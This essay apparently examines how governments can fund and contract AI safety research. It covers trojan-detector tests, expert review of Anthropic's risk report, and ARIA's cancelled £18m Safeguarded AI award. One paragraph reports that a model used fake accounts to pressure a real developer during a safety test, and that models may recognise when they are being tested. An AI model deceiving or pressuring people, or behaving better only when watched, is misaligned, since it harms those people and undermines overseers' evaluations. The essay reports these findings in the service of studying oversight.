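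This is a serious problem for payment by results. Suppose a government promised Anthropic or a research laboratory £5m for showing that a new model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The October review would seem to support paying, because the reviewers agreed with that conclusion. But if the model was low-risk because it wasn't capable enough to do much harm, the alignment research might have contributed nothing. And if the methods would have given a reassuring answer even if the risk was high, that answer was very weak evidence that the risk was low.

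Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. A contract that paid for fewer incidents would have paid in full under either explanation.

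Reviewers can establish less when they see less of the evidence. The October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. A government reading the public version therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

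### Making weak measures more reliable

A government can use hidden tests for any tool that gives a definite answer, such as a trojan detector. Hidden tests prevent a supplier from memorising the answers, but each published score reveals a little about the test's contents. Repeated attempts also reward luck. A detector that guesses has about a 7% chance of classifying at least nine of 12 models correctly. A supplier that could submit 20 such detectors and keep the best score would have a 78% chance. The government should limit the number of attempts and base payment on a final set of models that nobody has used before.

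An independent test team prevents researchers from choosing the tests that suit them. The team needs enough money and expertise to keep producing new tests, which can require training thousands of models, as it did in TrojAI. The team's own assumptions can still skew the test. TrojAI's testers excluded weak trojans from the official test, and only a later experiment showed how much this mattered. A government could spend part of the testing budget on a second group to find cases the main test leaves out.

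Paying another laboratory to repeat the work is useful when a result will lead to more spending. Suppose half the methods that teams report as successful really work, and a second laboratory confirms 90% of those but also mistakenly confirms 20% of the rest. A method that passes is then 82% likely to work, up from 50%. A £100,000 replication of a £500,000 project would be a cheap check before spending several million pounds on a finished tool. But the second laboratory can easily reproduce a mistake if it uses the same flawed test, so it should also design at least one experiment of its own.

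Expert panels can judge work that has no agreed measure, so alignment prizes have relied on them. Panels work best when the experts share a definition of success, as they largely do in DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. In AI safety, experts may agree on the overall conclusion but disagree about the detail that determines payment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

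A panel can improve the research even if its verdict is too uncertain to base a large payment on. METR (2026) found in an earlier review that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, then wrote an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected the company to make. A government could pay researchers for their time, pay a panel for criticism halfway through, and require a written response to each objection. The panel should also state how confident it is and what evidence would change its mind, so that officials don't mistake a best guess for a test result.

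Governments can also pay for informative failures. If a team gets £200,000 for a method that works and nothing for one that doesn't, it can gain £200,000 by choosing a test that makes a failed method look successful. Paying £170,000 for a properly documented failure reduces that gain to £30,000.

But as in Manso's model, a bonus for failure can reward idleness, so the government should agree the experiment in advance and pay only if the team completes it and releases the data. It should also ask for an easy case that any competent version of the method would solve, such as a detector finding an obvious planted fault. If the detector finds the obvious fault but misses subtle ones, the government has learned something about the method. If it misses both, the team may just have built it badly.

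## What happens when AI progress overtakes the contract

A research team can pass every test in its contract and still deliver something nobody needs, because a new AI model already does the job. In 2025 ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, decided this was likely to happen with the largest award in its AI safety programme and cancelled it before choosing a winner.

### ARIA changes its plan

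Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme that began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to get useful work from powerful AI models without having to trust them. A model would stay inside a secure facility and design narrower systems, such as one for balancing an electricity grid. Each system would come with mathematical evidence that it met agreed safety limits, and a "gatekeeper" would check that evidence before anyone used the system.

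The programme had three parts:

- **Tooling** would produce the mathematical languages and software for describing a system and checking proofs about it. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2m for the software.
- **Machine learning** would adapt the best AI models to write the descriptions and proofs. ARIA planned to give £18m to a single nonprofit.
- **Applications** would try the method in fields such as energy and healthcare. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m for a first phase and planned £8.4m for a second.

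ARIA started looking for people to do the machine learning work in August 2024, with its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024). The following April, it offered up to five teams a total of £1m to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In that call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA warned that it might fund none of the proposals. In June it opened the £18m competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

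The competition's June call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to write 30 to 50 pages, most of them about how they would run and secure the organisation. They also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. Companies and universities couldn't hold the award, so many applicants would have had to set up a new nonprofit.

ARIA knew that AI would improve during the project, so it asked applicants how they would use AI to speed up their research and how much of their predicted progress would come from general improvements in AI. But it underestimated the pace. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for to arrive soon "by default".

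Dalrymple thought he would probably reject every applicant, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop the competition so close to its deadline. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

ARIA moved the £18m into tooling. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, gives a second reason for the shift to tooling: governments had become less likely to agree soon on a gatekeeper system. The programme now aims to help AI agents write software with proofs that it is secure, starting with cybersecurity.

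The new plan is better suited to fast progress. A team adapting models to write proofs competes with AI companies, whose next model may make its work unnecessary. Software for checking proofs becomes more useful as models get better at writing them. A government that expects rapid progress should prefer to buy things that become more valuable as AI improves.

Some evidence suggests Dalrymple was right about the pace. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit by itself, a job that might take an engineer two to 17 weeks. However, this was ordinary programming, and nobody can know what the £18m team would have discovered. The argument that AI companies will do the work anyway is also an easy excuse for cancelling almost any research. It is more convincing for proof-writing, which companies want for their own products, than for research that might show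 their models to be unsafe.

### Who paid for the change

ARIA lost little, because it had set aside at most £1m for the proposals, about 5% of what it planned to spend on both phases, and it kept the £18m award. Applicants without first-phase funding had written their proposals at their own expense, and some had probably lined up staff and donors too. If ten such teams each spent £40,000, they would have lost £400,000 together. ARIA could have offered all ten £50,000 each in compensation, at a total cost of less than 3% of the award, and this might have made strong teams more willing to enter its next competition.

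ARIA also dropped the second phase that the applications teams might have competed for, though its *Safeguarded AI* page says existing projects will run to completion. The two cancelled competitions were worth £26.4m, or 45% of the whole programme.

A signed contract would have made the decision much harder. Spending £18m evenly over two years comes to £750,000 a month, so six months' delay would have cost £4.5m. By then the nonprofit would have hired researchers, built secure facilities and begun using other donors' money. It would also have argued, perhaps correctly, that it could adapt its plans to the new models.

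Other teams would have depended on it too. It was due to approve the requirements for the tooling software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. Ammann's plan still lists maintenance of the toolkit among its open questions.

ARIA was unusually free to stop. It spent £152m in 2025–26, about £32m less than Parliament had authorised. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) explains that the agency doesn't try to spend up to its limit. An official who expects to lose any unspent money has more reason to sign a doubtful award.

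### Choosing a team can take longer than releasing a model

Dalrymple based his decision on four or five leading models released over about a year, or one every two and a half to three months. ARIA had allowed eight and a half months from its first call for machine learning proposals to a signed award, enough time for about three more models to be released. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) shows similar times for large awards in other fields but much shorter times for small projects.

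| Competition | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's £18m award (planned) | April to December 2025 | 8½ months |
| ARIA's £55m mitochondria programme (planned) | October 2025 to June 2026 | 8 months |
| Alignment Project, first awards | July 2025 to February 2026 | 7 months |
| ARIA's cybersecurity call, to notification | September to November 2026 | Just under 3 months |
| ARIA's small projects on trust (planned) | October to December 2025 | 2 months |

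Even the faster cybersecurity call overlapped with a major AI model release. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a deadline of 31 October 2026 and a month for review. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on an index combining many AI tests, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter. A proposal that called a certain proof too hard for AI could have been out of date before the review ended.

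A government can save time by choosing a team first and settling the details later. ARIA planned to agree the final milestones with the winner of the £18m award at the start of the project. But a quick choice leaves less time to assess the team, so it suits small awards, where a mistake costs less.

### Leaving room to change a contract

Suppose a government signs a two-year research contract that costs £750,000 a month. Each month there is a 3% chance that a new model makes the rest of the work unnecessary, or a 52% chance over the two years. The government notices immediately and stops the work as soon as the contract allows.

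| What the government has agreed to | Average spending on unneeded work |
|---|---|
| The full two years | £5.0m |
| Three months' notice | £1.1m |
| Six-month phases | £1.0m |
| One month's notice | £0.4m |
| Two-month phases | £0.2m |

Most of the saving comes from being able to end the contract early at all. Cutting the notice period from three months to one saves only another £0.7m, but it could matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to leave a permanent job. DSIT's safety grants have a notice period of 30 working days (about six weeks), which is towards the shorter end of that range.

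Very short phases also use up research time. If each review takes the team a week, two-month phases cost about £1m more in staff time than six-month phases but avoid only £0.8m of unneeded work. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, after which a separate team attacks what they have built. These reviews are easier to justify because they also test the research.

An **option to extend**, which DARPA often uses for later phases, will probably cost the government money too, because the supplier has to keep its team available for work that may never come. The agreed price may also be too high by the time the government needs the work. The government can run a new competition instead, but that means waiting for the result.

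**Termination for convenience** lets a government end a contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Under the usual US rules for fixed-price work, the supplier can recover its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The supplier can still lose staff and future business.

They can also **renegotiate**. ARIA's *Standard Grant Agreement* (2024) requires the agency's written consent for any change to the project and lets it review a grant once a year or more often. Both sides may welcome a change of method, but they are less likely to agree on a change of price, because a supplier whose work has become cheaper would rather keep the original terms. Bajari and Tadelis's model suggests that a fixed price makes these discussions harder.

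Finally, a government can **revise its research agenda on a schedule**, as AI Forge does every six months, so that researchers know when priorities might change and can plan for it. This works best if the new agenda applies only to new awards. Otherwise, teams with projects already under way may spend more time adjusting to each new agenda than finishing their work.

### When research becomes cheaper

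AI progress can also change what the work costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

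A modest rise in the success rate can save much more labour, because people have to check the failures too. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. On average, using the agent saves 6% of the person's time at a 23% success rate and 29% at a 46% success rate.

AI can also reduce the number of experiments a team needs. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 human experts on each task, so work that took the expert £230,000 of computing would take the model £100,000. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A computing budget that looks sensible when a government signs a contract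 could be far too large a year later.

These results may not carry over to alignment research, which often has no clear score for an agent to learn from. The cost of writing evaluation software may therefore fall much faster than the cost of finding out whether an alignment method works.

Suppose a one-year project employs eight people at £200,000 each and needs £400,000 of computing. The total cost is £2m, and the supplier expects a £200,000 profit. Halfway through, better AI agents let four people do the remaining work, but using them adds £100,000 to the computing bill. The project now costs £1.7m.

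| Contract | Government pays | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | £2.2m | £500,000 |
| Incentive contract, savings split equally | £2.05m | £350,000 |
| Cost reimbursement, fixed fee | £1.9m | £200,000 |

Cost reimbursement looks best for the government, but the supplier gains nothing by using the agents. If it keeps all eight people on the project, the government still pays £2.2m. Under a fixed price, the supplier would adopt the agents quickly and keep the £300,000. Under the incentive contract, both sides gain. With a £2m grant and no profit for the team, the researchers could use the savings to do 21% more research than they had planned.

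If the government cut the price once it saw the saving, suppliers would learn to hide their savings, which is the ratchet effect that Laffont and Tirole described. It is better to agree in advance how to split any savings, or to ask for extra research instead of a refund.

The cost of computing could also cancel out the savings on staff. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the four people left on the project would use about $1.06m worth in six months, more than the £400,000 saved on salaries. A supplier on a fixed price would have good reason to use less, but one whose costs the government reimburses would not. In that case, the government needs to set a separate limit on computing or supply the computing itself.

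When costs are falling this fast, a government may do better to wait. If a £2m study will cost half as much in a year, delaying it by six months saves about £600,000. Waiting makes sense for a reference collection of old models, but much less sense for a test that could stop a dangerous model from being released next month.

### Some commitments should be long

The strongest objection to this flexibility is that good research takes time and good researchers want some security. Suppose a new team needs four months to hire its researchers and two more to get them working well. A one-year award then leaves six months of full work, or half its term, while a three-year award leaves 30 months, or 83%. A government that keeps changing direction may also attract teams that are good at writing proposals but have few other options, while the best researchers stay in their current jobs.

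Slow theoretical work is especially vulnerable to cancellation because it may have produced little by an early review. In Manso's model of innovation, researchers risk early failure only if the funder has promised them future rewards. If the funder reconsiders whether to continue a project every time a new AI model comes out, researchers will choose work they can finish before the next release.

ARIA kept some long commitments. In 2025 it signed five tooling contracts of 27 to 42 months, worth £12.8m in total. When the director changed, it left the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed at least 11 theory projects as active in September 2026. Ammann's plan describes tooling as a set of long-term bets and uses the applications work to see what current AI can do.

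The tooling call offered 27 to 30 months of funding, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Researchers could count on a year's work, and ARIA limited its loss if the approach became obsolete. A government could make this arrangement more attractive by promising staff three months' pay if it ends the funding early for reasons unrelated to their performance.

Computing is also a sensible long-term commitment, because researchers can use it on whatever problem matters most at the time. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that NVIDIA will provide $50m worth of computing a year for five years. A fixed number of hours on today's chips would lose value as better chips arrived, so a long agreement should let researchers move to newer hardware.

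A long commitment can still be a mistake, because ARIA's toolkit will be worth less if AI companies build a better one or if agents turn out to be too unreliable to help with difficult proofs. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA reserves the right to pause the cybersecurity call, close it early or make no awards in a given round. That protects the agency's money, but a team thinking of hiring two proof engineers would probably want to know how much notice it will get.
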